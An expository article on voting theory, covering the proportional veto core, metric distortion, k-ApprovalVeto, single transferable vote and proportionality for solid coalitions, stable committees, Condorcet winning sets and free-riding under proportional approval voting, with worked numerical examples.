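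They objected that the veto core is hard to compute, often leaves several winners and is "extremely manipulable". *Computing the proportional veto core* addresses the first objection with an efficient algorithm and the second with veto by consumption. Manipulation remains a problem. The same paper gives an efficient way for a voter to find a false ballot that improves the worst option in the core, whenever such a ballot exists. But the gains from a false ballot are limited, because a group's veto does not depend on anyone else's ballot. In the 60/40 profile, the 60 cannot bring a back. If they all report a-c-b, the lie that can elect a under Borda scoring, they block b instead of c. That leaves only c, which all 100 people like less than b.

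### Scoring rules and the two-thirds threshold

Majorities and minorities conflict in another way under scoring rules, which give each option points for its place in each voter's ranking. The *majority-loser criterion* requires that an option never win if more than half the voters rank it last. This protection is much weaker than the veto core's, but no scoring rule can satisfy both this criterion and the majority criterion.

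With three options, let a first place be worth 1 point, a second place s points and a last place nothing. Suppose 51 people rank x-y-z and 49 rank y-z-x. The majority criterion requires x to win, but x has 51 points and y has 49 + 51s, so y wins if s is more than 2/51. With enough voters and a slim enough majority, the same failure occurs for any s above zero, so plurality (s = 0) is the only one of these rules that meets the criterion.

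Now suppose that just under half the voters rank x first, just over half rank it last, and y and z share the other places evenly. Then x averages about half a point per voter, while y and z each average about a quarter of a point plus half of s. To stop x from winning, s must be at least one half, the value in Borda scoring. No value of s meets both criteria, since one requires s to be zero and the other requires at least one half. Rules that do not simply add up points can meet both, as instant runoff does.

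Kondratev and Nesterov also studied *second-order positional dominance*, which requires that an option not win if another outscores it under every convex scoring rule. A scoring rule is *convex* if each step up the ranking adds points and no step adds fewer than the one below it. Borda scoring, where all steps are equal, is an example.

In their four-option example, 29 people rank a-b-c-d, 28 rank b-a-c-d, 22 rank c-d-a-b and 21 rank c-d-b-a. A majority of 57 ranks a and b as its top two. Yet c has 43 first places and no last places, and it outscores both a and b under every convex rule. A rule that respects dominance therefore cannot elect either of the majority's top two options.

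A rule that respects dominance can guarantee a group one of its k shared favourites only if it requires the group to make up at least 2k/(3k + 1) of the voters. For a single favourite this is a half, so dominance is compatible with the majority criterion. For two favourites it is about 57.1 per cent, slightly more than the majority in the example has. The figure approaches two thirds as k grows, so a guarantee that covers any number of shared favourites needs a two-thirds majority. In the 60/40 profile, dominance does not decide between a and b, because b wins under Borda scoring but a wins under any scoring rule in which moving from second to first is worth more than twice as much as moving from last to second.

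### Metric distortion

Rankings do not show how much people would lose from a bad outcome, but they do limit the loss if we assume that voters and options are points in a space, with people further from the options they dislike more. Each person ranks the options from nearest to furthest. The voting rule uses only these rankings, so it may choose an option that is further from people, on average, than the best one. The *metric distortion* of an option is the largest possible ratio between its average distance from the voters and that of the best option, over all arrangements of the points that fit the rankings. A distortion of 1 would mean that the option is certainly the best, and a distortion of 3 that its average distance might be three times that of the best.

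Shah (2026), in *Improving Randomized Metric Distortion to 2.1441*, uses two voters to explain why no rule that always names a single winner can guarantee distortion below 3. One voter prefers a and the other prefers b. Suppose the first stands at a, while the second stands halfway between the two options and only just prefers b. The total distance to b is then three times the total distance to a. The mirror image of this arrangement reverses the ratio but produces the same rankings, so whichever option the rule picks may be the one three times as far away. Lotteries can do better, and the best known guarantee for them is 2.1441.

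A Condorcet winner never has distortion above 3. Some profiles have no Condorcet winner, but according to *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (2026), every profile has some option with distortion at most 3. Majority cycles therefore don't prevent a voting rule from achieving the best guarantee.

The distortion of an option depends mainly on how many people prefer it to the best one. Let p be the share who prefer the winner to the best option, and let the two options be one unit apart. People who prefer the winner are at least half a unit from the best option, so the average distance to the best option is at least p/2. These people lose nothing from the choice, and everyone else loses at most one unit, so the average loss is at most 1 − p. The ratio is therefore at most

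1 + (1 − p)/(p/2) = 2/p − 1.

In the 60/40 profile, 60 people prefer a to either other option, so its distortion is at most 2/0.6 − 1, or about 2.33. Only 40 prefer b to a, so the bound for b is 2/0.4 − 1 = 4. Both bounds are exact. The worst case for b occurs when the 60 stand at a and the 40 stand halfway between a and b, with c in the same place as b. If a and b are 1 unit apart, the average distance is 0.2 to a and 0.8 to b. The worst case for a occurs when the 40 stand at b and the 60 stand halfway, because choosing a then seriously harms the 40 and does little for the 60.

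So a is the safer choice by this measure, but only because wrongly choosing a would do less harm than wrongly choosing b. If the 40 do have much more at stake, b is better.

For any option in the veto core, at least 1/m of the voters prefer it to the best option. If fewer did, there would be enough other voters to block it. Putting p = 1/m into the formula gives a distortion of at most 2m − 1, which is 5 with three options and 19 with ten. Protecting minorities through the veto core can therefore greatly reduce average welfare when there are many options.

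### k-ApprovalVeto

Kizilkaya and Kempe analysed a family of rules that lets a group choose how much of this price to pay. A whole number k between 1 and m sets the strength of the veto, and the rule works as follows:

1. Every voter approves their k favourite options. Each option's score is the number of approvals it gets.
2. Every voter also has k vetoes. The rule goes through all nk vetoes one at a time, in some order.
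3. Each veto starts at the bottom of the voter's ranking, among the options still in the race. It eliminates any option whose score is already zero and moves up to the next.
4. When it reaches an option with a positive score, it takes one point away and stops. The option stays in the race for now, even if its score has just fallen to zero.
5. The options still in the race after the last veto win.

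There are as many vetoes as approvals, so every score ends at zero. An option loses only if some voter still has a veto to use against it after its points have run out. In the 60/40 profile the order of the vetoes makes no difference to the result:

| k | Scores of a, b, c | Winner | Distortion guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60, 40, 0 | a | 3 |
| 2 | 60, 100, 40 | b | 5 |
| 3 | 100, 100, 100 | b | 5 |

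With k = 1, the 40 voters have only 40 vetoes, too few to remove a's 60 points. The 60 voters immediately eliminate c, which has no points, and then eliminate b by removing its 40 points, so a wins. With k = 2, the 40 voters have 80 vetoes, enough to eliminate a, which still has only 60 points because none of them approves it. The 60 voters eliminate c, so b wins. With k = m, every voter approves every option, so all options start with n points and the possible winners are exactly the options in the proportional veto core.

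At k = 1 the rule is a version of PluralityVeto, which has the lowest distortion possible without a lottery. Kizilkaya and Kempe (2023), in *Generalized Veto Core and a Practical Voting Rule with Optimal Metric Distortion*, showed that PluralityVeto and the veto core differ only in how many vetoes it takes to eliminate each option. The veto core requires the same number for every option, while PluralityVeto requires as many as the option has first-place votes, which makes popular options harder for a minority to block. A larger k makes the scores more equal.

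To measure the protection, Kizilkaya and Kempe define the *ℓ-mutual minority criterion*. Suppose all members of a group T rank every option in a set S below every option outside it. If the group's share of the voters is greater than |S|/ℓ, where |S| is the number of options in S, the criterion bars every option in S from winning. With ℓ = 1 it bars nothing. With ℓ = 2 it bars an option that more than half the voters rank last, and with ℓ = m the group needs only a proportional share, more than |S|/m of the voters. An option's *mutual minority protection* is the highest ℓ for which it meets the criterion. In the 60/40 profile this is 2 for a, because 40 per cent is less than a half but more than a third, and 3 for b.

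Every winner of k-ApprovalVeto has protection of at least k. The options in S can have at most n points each, so at most n|S| in total. The group has k|T| vetoes, and its members use them only against S while any option in S remains. If |T|/n is greater than |S|/k, then k|T| is greater than n|S|, and the group eliminates all of S. The guarantee is only a minimum. With k = 2 it would allow a to win the 60/40 profile, but a loses because it starts with 60 points, not the full 100.

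The metric distortion of every winner is at most 2 min(k + 1, m) − 1. This bound rises by 2 each time k increases by 1, until it reaches the veto core's 2m − 1. No better general bound is possible. For k = 2, the worst case has three people and three options, and each option is a different person's last choice. Two people are almost exactly at the third option's location. The other person is nearly as close to it as to the first two options, but ranks it just behind them. All three options can win, but the total distance from the three people to either of the first two is about five times their total distance to the third.

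The order of the vetoes can affect the outcome in other profiles, so the rule does not always treat voters alike. Letting everyone veto simultaneously and at the same speed solves this. For k = 1, the simultaneous version still guarantees a distortion of 3, and Kizilkaya and Kempe (2023) show that it meets the majority and majority-loser criteria, among others.

A larger k therefore gives minorities more protection but weakens the guarantee for average welfare. Kizilkaya and Kempe found that it does not improve the guarantee for people who are badly off. They replaced the average distance with the distance of the person furthest from the winner. Every possible winner then has a distortion of at most 3, whatever k is. Any Pareto-efficient option achieves this, so in the 60/40 profile the guarantee is the same for a, which the 40 rank last, as for b.

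They also measured distortion at percentiles, such as the distance that 80 per cent of voters do not exceed. For percentiles of at least k/(k + 1) the distortion is at most 5, and below that it has no limit. A larger k therefore narrows the range of percentiles with a guarantee, without improving the guarantee. In the 60/40 profile, if the 60 stand at a and the 40 at b, the median distance is zero to a and positive to b, so the ratio for b is infinite.

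Kizilkaya and Kempe leave this mismatch unresolved and suggest that the minority principle may need a different welfare measure. The mismatch probably arises partly because both measures depend on a single person's distance. The worst-off person's distance is the same whether one person or 40 people are that far away, whereas a veto depends on how many people object. It is also unknown whether another rule could protect minorities as well as k-ApprovalVeto does while giving up less average welfare.

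## Ranked ballots for a committee: proportional seats and cyclic blocs

If the 100 people in the 60/40 profile fill two seats instead of choosing a single winner, they can elect both a and b. Sharing out seats is easy when each ballot names a party, but ranked ballots name only candidates, so a rule has to use the rankings to identify which groups of voters deserve seats. Most work on this problem builds on a definition the philosopher Michael Dummett gave in 1984.

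### Solid coalitions and quotas

A *solid coalition* is a group of voters who all rank the same set of candidates above every other candidate, though they may disagree on the order within the set. A voter can belong to several solid coalitions. In the 60/40 profile, the 40 people form one for b alone and another for b and c together.

A *quota* is the number of voters that earns one seat. With n voters and k seats, the *Hare quota* is n/k and the *Droop quota* is n/(k + 1). Aziz, Lederer and colleagues (2024) state Dummett's *proportionality for solid coalitions* (PSC) in *Committee Monotonicity and Proportional Representation for Ranked Preferences*. PSC requires that, for every whole number ℓ, a solid coalition with more than ℓ × n/(k + 1) members gets at least ℓ of the candidates it supports, or all of them if it supports fewer than ℓ. A weaker version uses the Hare quota and applies to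 coalitions of at least ℓ × n/k voters. A threshold below the Droop quota would not work, because k + 1 equal groups could each claim one of the k seats.

With two seats, the Droop quota in the 60/40 profile is 33⅓. Both groups exceed it, so PSC requires electing a and b. The Hare quota is 50, which the group of 40 does not reach, so the Hare version of PSC would allow a committee of a and c, even though all 100 people prefer b to c.

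With one seat, the Droop quota is half the voters. PSC then requires only that if more than half the voters rank a set of candidates on top, the winner comes from that set. This implies the majority criterion, so in the 60/40 profile a must win and the 40 get nothing. PSC protects minorities only when there are several seats. A group with 40 per cent of the voters needs a committee of at least two to be guaranteed a seat, and a group with 10 per cent needs at least ten. This protection differs from the veto core's for a single winner. PSC gives the 40 a seat for b but does not let them keep a, their last choice, off the committee.

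### The single transferable vote

The best-known rule that satisfies PSC is the single transferable vote, or STV, which Australia, Ireland and Malta use to elect national legislatures. Each ballot counts for its highest-ranked remaining candidate. A candidate who reaches the quota wins a seat, and votes above the quota pass to the next candidates on that candidate's ballots. If nobody reaches the quota, the candidate with the fewest votes drops out, and that candidate's ballots pass to the next candidates ranked on them.

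Suppose 100 people fill three seats, so that the Droop quota is 25:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 34 | p-q-r-t-s |
| 14 | q-r-p-t-s |
| 12 | r-q-p-t-s |
| 21 | s-t-p-q-r |
| 19 | t-s-p-q-r |

The first three groups form a solid coalition of 60 for p, q and r, which earns two seats. The other two form a solid coalition of 40 for s and t, which earns one.

1. Candidate p has 34 votes and wins a seat. The 9 surplus votes go to q, who now has 23.
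2. Nobody else has 25 votes, so r drops out with 12. These go to q, who wins a seat with 35 and has a surplus of 10.
3. The surplus goes to t, the next candidate still in the count on those ballots. With 29 votes, t wins the last seat.

The 40 get their seat, but leftover votes from the 60 decide who fills it. Among the 40, s was ahead of t by 21 to 19. PSC guarantees a coalition a number of seats, but it doesn't guarantee that the candidates the coalition prefers within its own set will fill them.

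STV satisfies PSC because a coalition's votes cannot transfer outside its set of candidates while any of them is still in the count. Suppose a coalition has more than ℓ quotas and only ℓ of its candidates have not been eliminated, including j who already have seats. Those j have used up j quotas. The other ℓ − j share more than ℓ − j quotas, so at least one has more than a quota and wins a seat. The same argument then applies to the rest, so none of them is eliminated.

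In *Properties of Preferential Election Rules*, Woodall (1994) calls PSC with the Droop quota "a sine qua non for a fair election rule". That article and later papers show which other desirable properties a rule cannot have if it satisfies this condition.

### Extra support that costs a candidate the seat

Under STV, a candidate can lose because some voters moved that candidate up their ballots. Woodall (1995), in *Monotonicity*, gives an example with one seat and the rankings of the three-way cycle. Eleven people rank a-b-c, ten rank b-c-a and nine rank c-a-b, so c drops out and a wins. If two of the ten had moved a to the top and ranked a-b-c, b would have had eight votes and dropped out first. Those votes would have gone to c, who would have beaten a 17 to 13.

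Woodall thinks this failure is less serious than it looks. Whoever wins in a majority cycle, a majority of voters prefer some other candidate, so we cannot say that the rule elected the wrong one. If voters submit only these three rankings, the failure occurs only when there is a cycle, but Woodall also points out that it can occur without one when other rankings are allowed.

For example, suppose 39 people rank a-c-b, 35 rank b-c-a and 26 rank c-a-b. Candidate c is the Condorcet winner but drops out first, and a then beats b by 65 to 35. Now let 10 of the 35 move a from last place to first. That leaves b with 25 first-place votes, so b drops out instead of c, and c beats a by 51 to 49. The original profile is even single-peaked, since nobody ranks c last.

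With several seats, new voters can harm the candidate they rank first by changing the quota. In a two-seat election that Woodall describes, 300 voters elect a and d. If 24 more voters join and rank d first, the quota rises from 100 to 108 and a's surplus falls from 20 votes to 12, so c drops out instead of b. c's votes then pass to b, who takes d's seat.

Avoiding such failures means giving up other properties. Under STV, adding a lower preference to a ballot can neither harm nor help the candidates already on it, and supporters value both guarantees. Woodall (1996), in *Monotonicity and Single-Seat Election Rules*, proves that no rule can combine both guarantees with the single-seat version of PSC and also ensure that a candidate never loses because some voters switch to ballots listing that candidate alone. Woodall's own alternative goes through the coalitions from largest to smallest and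 removes every candidate outside the set each one supports, skipping a coalition if this would remove all remaining candidates. It lets lower preferences harm higher ones, but has five monotonicity properties that single-seat STV lacks. Woodall found no sensible way to extend it to several seats. According to Aziz and colleagues, it is still open whether any committee rule can satisfy both PSC and candidate monotonicity, which requires that extra support never cause a candidate to lose a seat.

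PSC also conflicts with *consistency*, which requires that a candidate who wins in each of two districts also win when the districts' ballots are counted together. Peyton Young proved that, among single-winner rules that treat all voters and all candidates equally, the consistent ones are essentially the scoring rules. With three options, plurality is the only scoring rule that meets even the majority criterion, and it fails PSC. If 30 people rank a-b-c, 25 rank b-a-c and 45 put c first, plurality elects c, although 55 people prefer both a and b to c. Woodall regrets the conflict but notes that hardly anyone would notice it, since officials do not normally count an election both by district and as a whole.

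### Adding a seat

*Committee monotonicity* requires that increasing the number of seats never remove anyone from the committee. It matters when nobody knows the final number of seats in advance. For example, a website that shows ten hotels should not withdraw any of them when the user asks for ten more. STV and the other well-known rules that satisfy PSC fail this condition because they depend on a quota that changes with the number of seats.

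Whether this is a fault depends on the committee's purpose. *Properties of Multiwinner Voting Rules* (2015) calls the condition imperative for choosing the finalists of a competition, but warns that it may prevent a committee from being representative. The warning goes back to Duncan Black. Suppose there are three candidates, left (l), middle (m) and right (r), and 45 people rank them l-m-r, 10 rank them m-l-r and 45 rank them r-m-l. With one seat, m is the natural choice, since it beats both rivals 55 to 45. With two seats, the Droop quota is 33⅓, so PSC requires l and r.

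A rule that satisfies both PSC and committee monotonicity must therefore choose l or r when there is one seat. It cannot choose r, because 55 people rank l and m above it, so it must choose l, although 55 people prefer m to l. PSC and committee monotonicity are thus incompatible with Condorcet consistency, even on a single-peaked profile with no majority cycle. Woodall considers committee monotonicity "plain wrong" because of a similar example. That seems right for a parliament with a fixed number of seats, but a list that people read from the top needs committee monotonicity, whatever other properties it rules out.

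Until 2024 nobody knew whether any rule could satisfy both PSC and committee monotonicity. Aziz and colleagues showed that any rule satisfying PSC for strict rankings can be made committee monotone by using it to remove candidates one at a time. The procedure starts with every candidate on the committee, applies the rule with one seat fewer, and removes the candidate left out. It then repeats this step with the remaining candidates until the committee has the right size.

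This preserves PSC because a solid coalition that deserves ℓ seats on the final committee never drops below ℓ candidates. Earlier rounds have more seats and hence a lower quota, so the coalition deserves at least ℓ seats in those rounds too. While more than ℓ of its candidates remain, it can lose one and still have enough to fill its ℓ seats. Once exactly ℓ remain, the coalition is still solid for those ℓ, so the rule must keep them all.

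They also designed the Solid Coalition Refinement rule, which narrows its choice from larger sets of candidates to smaller ones. It treats every set of candidates as a party whose votes come from the people who solidly support it. The next seat goes to the set with the most votes per seat, counting the new seat. If that set contains several unelected candidates, the rule applies the same comparison to its smaller subsets. In the 60/40 profile, a wins the first seat with 60 votes. For the second seat, the set of a and b would have 60/2 = 30 votes per seat, while b alone has 40, so b wins it. The rule needs no quota. When voters may leave candidates unranked, removing people who ranked none of the winners does not change the result, a property that other researchers had conjectured to be incompatible with PSC.

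No voting rule can satisfy both committee monotonicity and a proportionality requirement called *Rank-JR*. Rank-JR requires that, for every rank r, if at least n/k voters all have some candidate in common among their top r, the committee includes a top-r candidate of at least one of them. Unlike PSC, Rank-JR applies to voters who share a second choice but have different first choices.

The proof needs only four voters, each with a different first choice (c₁, c₂, c₃ or c₄) and all with d second. With two seats, any two voters make up a Hare quota, so d must be elected. Otherwise, at least two voters would have neither their first choice nor d on the committee, which violates the condition for r = 2. With four seats, each voter makes up a quota alone, so the four first choices fill the committee and leave no seat for d. This conflict does not depend on a cycle either, since d beats each of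 the others by three to one.

### Almost-solid coalitions

PSC can be fragile, because a voter who ranks one outside candidate above a member of the set no longer counts towards the coalition for that set. Micha and Kizilkaya therefore proposed *robust PSC*, under which a coalition loses at most one guaranteed seat for each different outside candidate who disrupts it in this way. Suppose a group is large enough for four seats, but half its members rank the same outsider above some of the group's candidates. Only the other half then counts as a coalition for that set under PSC, so PSC guarantees two seats, while robust PSC guarantees three.

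No smaller penalty would work on every profile. STV satisfies robust PSC, which is a good argument for it. The Expanding Approvals Rule, which elects candidates as voters gradually approve more of their rankings, satisfies PSC but can fail the robust version. It satisfies Rank-PJR+, a stronger relative of Rank-JR, which STV can fail. Micha and Kizilkaya modified the rule to satisfy both robust PSC and Rank-PJR+ when the number of seats is fixed, although the computing time grows exponentially with that number.

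The guarantee of seats for almost-solid coalitions is also linked to the proportional veto. If every voter's ranking and the collective ranking are reversed, it becomes a guarantee that groups can keep sets of candidates they dislike away from the top.

### Six voters and three seats

Robust PSC still requires a group to agree mostly on a set of candidates. One could instead let any group large enough for a seat object if its members all prefer the same unelected candidate to everyone on the committee. *Group Fairness in Committee Selection* (Cheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) assumes that each voter judges a committee by the member they rank highest. A candidate x *blocks* a committee of k members if at least n/k voters prefer x to every member. A committee that no candidate blocks is *stable*, and the stable committees form the *core*.

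Letting larger groups propose several candidates at once makes no difference. If at least 2n/k voters prefer some pair of candidates to the committee, each does so because of their favourite in the pair. At least one of the two is therefore the favourite of at least n/k of these voters and blocks the committee on its own.

PSC can always be satisfied, but the core can be empty. In the example that Cheng and colleagues use to show this, six people elect three of six candidates. Two blocs of three voters each form a three-way cycle over their own candidates, and each bloc ranks its own candidates above all the others:

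| First bloc | Second bloc |
|---|---|
| a-b-c, then d, e, f | d-e-f, then a, b, c |
| b-c-a, then d, e, f | e-f-d, then a, b, c |
| c-a-b, then d, e, f | f-d-e, then a, b, c |

With only three seats, at least one bloc gets no more than one of its own candidates. Suppose it is the first bloc, and its one seat goes to a. The people who rank b-c-a and c-a-b both prefer c to a and to anyone from the other bloc. Two people make a full Hare quota (6/3), so c blocks the committee. Similarly, if b has the seat, two people prefer a, and if c has it, two prefer b. If the bloc has no seat, any of its candidates blocks. The same argument applies to the second bloc, so every possible committee is blocked.

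This complaint does not show a violation of PSC. The two objectors both prefer c to a, but the smallest set of candidates that both rank on top is {a, b, c}. PSC entitles them to one seat from that set, and a fills it.

The cycle need not show up in the electorate as a whole. If all three members of the second bloc rank a over b over c, then a beats b by five to one and c by four to two. Nobody could detect the first bloc's cycle from the overall majorities, but that bloc still has no stable representative.

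This problem does not arise when preferences are single-peaked. If voters are ordered by the positions of their favourite candidates, the committee can consist of the favourites of voters spaced about one Droop quota apart. Any other candidate x lies between two neighbouring members of the committee or beyond the member at either end. By Black's argument about the median voter, only voters whose favourites lie in the same gap as x can prefer x to every member, and they are too few to block. However, PSC, committee monotonicity and Condorcet consistency still conflict on single-peaked profiles.

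Stability protects more groups than PSC does, but it guarantees large groups fewer seats. Suppose a group of 60 voters and a group of 40 are filling ten seats, and each group shares its own ranked list of ten candidates. A committee with the top candidate from each list and eight candidates whom nobody likes is stable, because every voter's first choice is on it. PSC would give the group of 60 at least six seats. Stability judges a committee by each voter's favorite member, which makes sense if each voter wants one trusted spokesperson, but not if the committee decides by majority vote.

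### Lotteries and approximately stable committees

Drawing the committee at random can restore stability. A *stable lottery* is a probability distribution over committees such that, for every candidate x, the expected number of people who prefer x to every committee member is less than n/k. Cheng and colleagues proved that a stable lottery always exists.

With ranked ballots, suppose a challenger draws a candidate x at random from a known distribution, and the organiser responds by drawing a committee of k candidates independently from the same distribution. The k + 1 draws are interchangeable to any given voter, so the chance that x is the voter's strict favourite is at most 1/(k + 1). On average, therefore, at most n/(k + 1) voters prefer x to the committee. The organiser can achieve this bound against every distribution, so by the minimax theorem for two-player games, a single lottery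 over committees achieves it against every challenger.

In the six-voter example, a coin toss can decide which bloc gets two seats, and each bloc's seats can be filled at random from its candidates. A candidate such as c then has an average of one objector when the first bloc has one seat and 1/3 when it has two. The overall average is 2/3, well below the limit of 2.

However, once the draw is over, two people can still object to whatever committee comes out. The lottery helps most when a group repeats the choice many times. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a shared computer memory whose contents can change from one period to the next. The lottery helps little for a parliament that sits for four years, because voters live with the result of one draw rather than the average over all possible draws.

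The alternative is to keep a fixed committee and require more voters for an objection. *Approximately Stable Committee Selection* (2019) starts from a lottery and turns it step by step into a single committee. For ranked ballots, this method gives a committee of k members such that at most a 16/k share of the voters prefer any given outside candidate to every member. Charikar, Ramakrishnan and Wang (2026), in *An Exposition of Five Candidates Suffice for a Majority*, report that later work reduced the constant from 16 to 9.82 and then to 4.91. *Computation of Approximately Stable Committees in Approval-based Elections* (2025) gives a constant of 32 for any preferences over committees in which extra members never make a committee worse.

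Even a constant of 4.91 is weak for small committees. With three or four seats, the bound is above 100 per cent and guarantees nothing. With 50 seats, a group might need almost 10 per cent of the voters to be guaranteed protection, although the proportional share for one seat is 2 per cent. The conjectured best bound for k seats is 2/(k + 1), and *MILP the Gap* (2026) proves it when k + 1 is at least eight ninths of the number of candidates. Few elections have almost as many seats as candidates, so the conjecture remains open for most elections.

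### Condorcet winning sets

One can also fix the size of the objecting group at half the voters, rather than fixing the number of seats, and ask how many candidates must be elected to prevent such a group from forming. A *Condorcet winning set* is a committee such that, for every outside candidate, fewer than half the voters prefer that candidate to all its members. A set with one member is a Condorcet winner, apart from ties. In the three-way cycle no single candidate qualifies, but any two do. If a and b are elected, only the voters who rank c first, a third of the total, prefer c to both.

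Edith Elkind, Jérôme Lang and Abdallah Saffidine introduced the idea in 2011. They found elections that need three members and proved an upper bound logarithmic in the number of candidates. Charikar, Lassota and colleagues (2024), in *Six Candidates Suffice to Win a Voter Majority*, proved that six members are enough for any number of voters and candidates. Song, Nguyen and Lin (2025) lowered the bound to five in *A Few Good Choices*, the best proven so far.

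Charikar and colleagues give a short version of the proof. For any probability distribution over the candidates, let a voter's *rank* for candidate x be the probability that the voter prefers x to a random draw. The proof then has three steps:

1. For any number t between 0 and 1, there is a distribution under which no candidate has a rank above t with more than a share 1 − t of the voters. This step uses a fixed-point theorem.
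2. Draw k candidates from that distribution. Call a voter *uncovered* if the voter prefers some candidate of rank t or less to everyone drawn. For each voter the probability of this is at most tᵏ, so some committee leaves at most a share tᵏ of the voters uncovered.
3. Anyone who prefers an outside candidate x to this committee is either uncovered or gives x a rank above t. At most a share 1 − t + tᵏ of the voters can therefore prefer x.

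With k = 5 and the best choice of t, about 0.67, the total is 46.5 per cent, which is less than half. With k = 4 the total is at best 52.8 per cent, so the argument narrowly fails.

Elkind, Lang and Saffidine conjectured that three members are always enough for a Condorcet winning set, and *Winning in the Limit* (2026) describes the conjecture as still open. *Condorcet-Winning Sets and Peer Selection in Planar Metric Elections* (2026) cites computations suggesting that four are enough in general. Epoch AI's *Condorcet Winning Sets* lists finding an election that needs four as an unsolved problem.

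The result depends on how one defines an objection. Suppose an objection arises whenever an outside candidate beats every committee member in separate majority votes, even if a different majority decides each vote. Then no fixed committee size prevents objections in every election. But Charikar, Ramakrishnan and Wang (2025) showed in *Approximately Dominating Sets in Elections* that a fixed size is enough if one ignores narrow defeats. For any margin ε, a committee whose size is at most a constant times 1/ε² ensures that no outsider beats all its members by more than a share ε of the voters. They build it by drawing from a *maximal lottery*, a random choice that no other random choice beats in expected pairwise majority support.

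Condorcet winning sets deal with cycles, but they do little for minorities. In the 60/40 profile, a alone is a Condorcet winning set, since only 40 people prefer b. In the six-voter example, a and d form one, although two people in each bloc prefer somebody else. It is always possible to choose five candidates so that no majority objects, but a group of 49 per cent may still like none of them.

### Between majority rule and proportionality

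Some electoral systems deliberately give the largest party or alliance more than its proportional share of seats. Italy, San Marino and Armenia have used *majority jackpots*, which guarantee some party a majority of the seats so that it can form a stable government. *Coalitions, Stability, and Majority Jackpots* (Scriven and Kohli, 2026) describes such guarantees with two numbers, p and r. Suppose at least a share p of the voters rank the same set of candidates at the top, in any order, and the number of candidates in the set equals a share r of the committee's seats, rounded up. Then *(p, r)-coalitions* requires that all of these candidates be elected. Setting p just above one half and r to 1 gives a majority the whole committee. In a committee of k seats, setting both p and r to 1/k gives a seat to the shared first choice of any group that makes up a Hare quota, or 1/k of the voters.

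A promise of this kind can be kept on every profile exactly when

⌈rk⌉ × ⌊1/p⌋ ≤ k,

where the brackets mean rounding up and rounding down. The first factor is the number of seats promised to each group, and the second is the largest number of separate groups that can claim them. A promise of half the seats to any half of the voters therefore works with ten seats but not with nine, because two equal groups could each claim five.

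The formula tests each guarantee separately, so two guarantees can both pass and still conflict. Suppose groups of 51 and 49 voters have separate lists of candidates for ten seats. The Droop quota is about 9.1, so proportionality for solid coalitions (PSC) guarantees each group at least five seats. A guarantee of six seats for the majority passes the test, but it leaves the minority at most four, one fewer than PSC requires.

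Scriven and Kohli's version of Dummett's criterion is also weaker than PSC, because it requires a group to agree on exactly as many top candidates as it deserves seats. Suppose there are three seats, and two of six voters rank a and b above everyone else, but in opposite orders. PSC guarantees that at least one of a and b is elected. Under (p, r)-coalitions, the two voters can't claim one seat because their first choices differ, and they are too few to claim two.

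## Approval committees and shared budgets: proportionality against honest reporting

On an *approval ballot*, voters mark as many options as they want without ranking them, so two voters who like both a and b can cast identical ballots even if one prefers a and the other prefers b. Theorists usually assume that a voter is equally happy with every marked option and equally unhappy with every other one.

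Under this assumption, majority cycles among options cannot occur, but proportionality still conflicts with honest reporting. Cycles are impossible because only people who approve exactly one of x and y take a side between them, so x beats y whenever x has more approvals in total, and totals can always be ranked. Ju (2010), in *Collective choice for simple preferences*, showed that majority rule is the only rule that meets standard conditions and always gives a consistent ranking of options for such voters. The three-way cycle becomes a tie, whether each group approves only its first choice or its top two.

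### Justified representation and PAV

The simplest way to fill k seats is *approval voting*, or AV, which elects the k candidates with the most approvals. It can ignore large minorities. If five voters approve a, b and c, four approve only d, and there are three seats, AV elects a, b and c.

*Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting* (2014) introduced a condition that excludes this result. *Justified representation* (JR) requires that if at least n/k voters all approve the same candidate, at least one of those voters approves a committee member. In the example n/k is 3, so the group of four must have a representative.

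JR guarantees a group at most one seat, however large the group is. Suppose ten voters fill five seats and six of them approve the same five candidates. JR is satisfied for this group if one of those candidates wins. Under *extended justified representation* (EJR), the guarantee grows with the group's size. If at least ℓ × n/k voters all approve the same ℓ candidates, at least one of these voters must have at least ℓ approved candidates on the committee. For the group of six, ℓ is 3, so at least one of them must have three approved candidates on the committee.

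*Proportional approval voting* (PAV), which T. N. Thiele proposed in the 1890s, satisfies EJR. A voter gives a committee 1 point for the first member they approve, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third and so on, and the committee with the most points wins. If each voter approves all the candidates of one party and no others, giving one more seat to a party with v voters and s seats adds v/(s + 1) points to the committee's total. For a party with 60 voters, successive seats add 60, 30, 20 and 15 points, and for a party with 40 voters, they add 40, 20 and 13⅓. With five seats to fill, PAV therefore elects three candidates from the larger party and two from the smaller one.

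### Free-riding

The falling points that make PAV proportional also reward dishonesty. Suppose two voters approve a and b, two approve a and c, and there are two seats. One of the voters who approve a and c then reports only c:

| Committee | Points with honest ballots | Points after the false ballot |
|---|---|---|
| a and b | 5 | 4 |
| a and c | 5 | 4.5 |
| b and c | 4 | 4 |

If the tie between the first two committees is broken in favor of a and b, the false ballot changes the winners to a and c, and the voter who cast it gets two approved members instead of one. Candidate a still wins without this voter's approval because three other voters support a. But PAV now treats this voter as having no other representative, so electing c adds a full point to the committee's score instead of half a point.

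This manipulation is called *free-riding*, and it does not depend on ties. Peters (2021), in *Proportionality and Strategyproofness in Multiwinner Elections*, gives an example with three seats in which three voters approve a, b and c and two approve a, b and d. PAV elects a, b and c. If one of the latter two voters reports only d, PAV elects a, b and d.

Groups can do the same. Suppose everyone in the 60/40 profile approves their top two options and there are two seats. PAV elects a and b, with 130 points against 120 for b and c. If 21 of the 40 drop b from their ballots, b and c win by 109.5 points to 109. The minority then gets both of its top two options, and the majority gets only one.

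Free-riding can also backfire, so *Free-Riding in Multi-Issue Decisions* (2023) defines it without assuming that the voter gains. If all four voters in the first example drop a, PAV elects b and c. The committee then excludes a, whom everyone approves, and the two voters who approve a and b lose a representative.

AV is strategyproof because dropping an approved candidate can only hurt that candidate, and adding a disliked one can only help that disliked candidate. But this holds only for voters who are indifferent among the options they approve. With one seat in the 60/40 profile, b wins under AV if everyone approves their top two, but the 60 people prefer a to b and can elect a by approving only a.

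### Peters' theorem

Peters proved that free-riding is not peculiar to PAV. The theorem first appeared in 2018, and Peters added the third condition below in 2020, after readers found a gap in the proof. It concerns rules that choose exactly one committee for every profile of approval ballots:

- **Proportionality.** Suppose any two ballots are either identical or have no candidate in common. If at least n/k voters approve c and nobody else, c wins a seat.
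- **Strategyproofness.** By dropping candidates from an honest ballot, no voter can keep every approved candidate who would have won anyway and gain at least one more.
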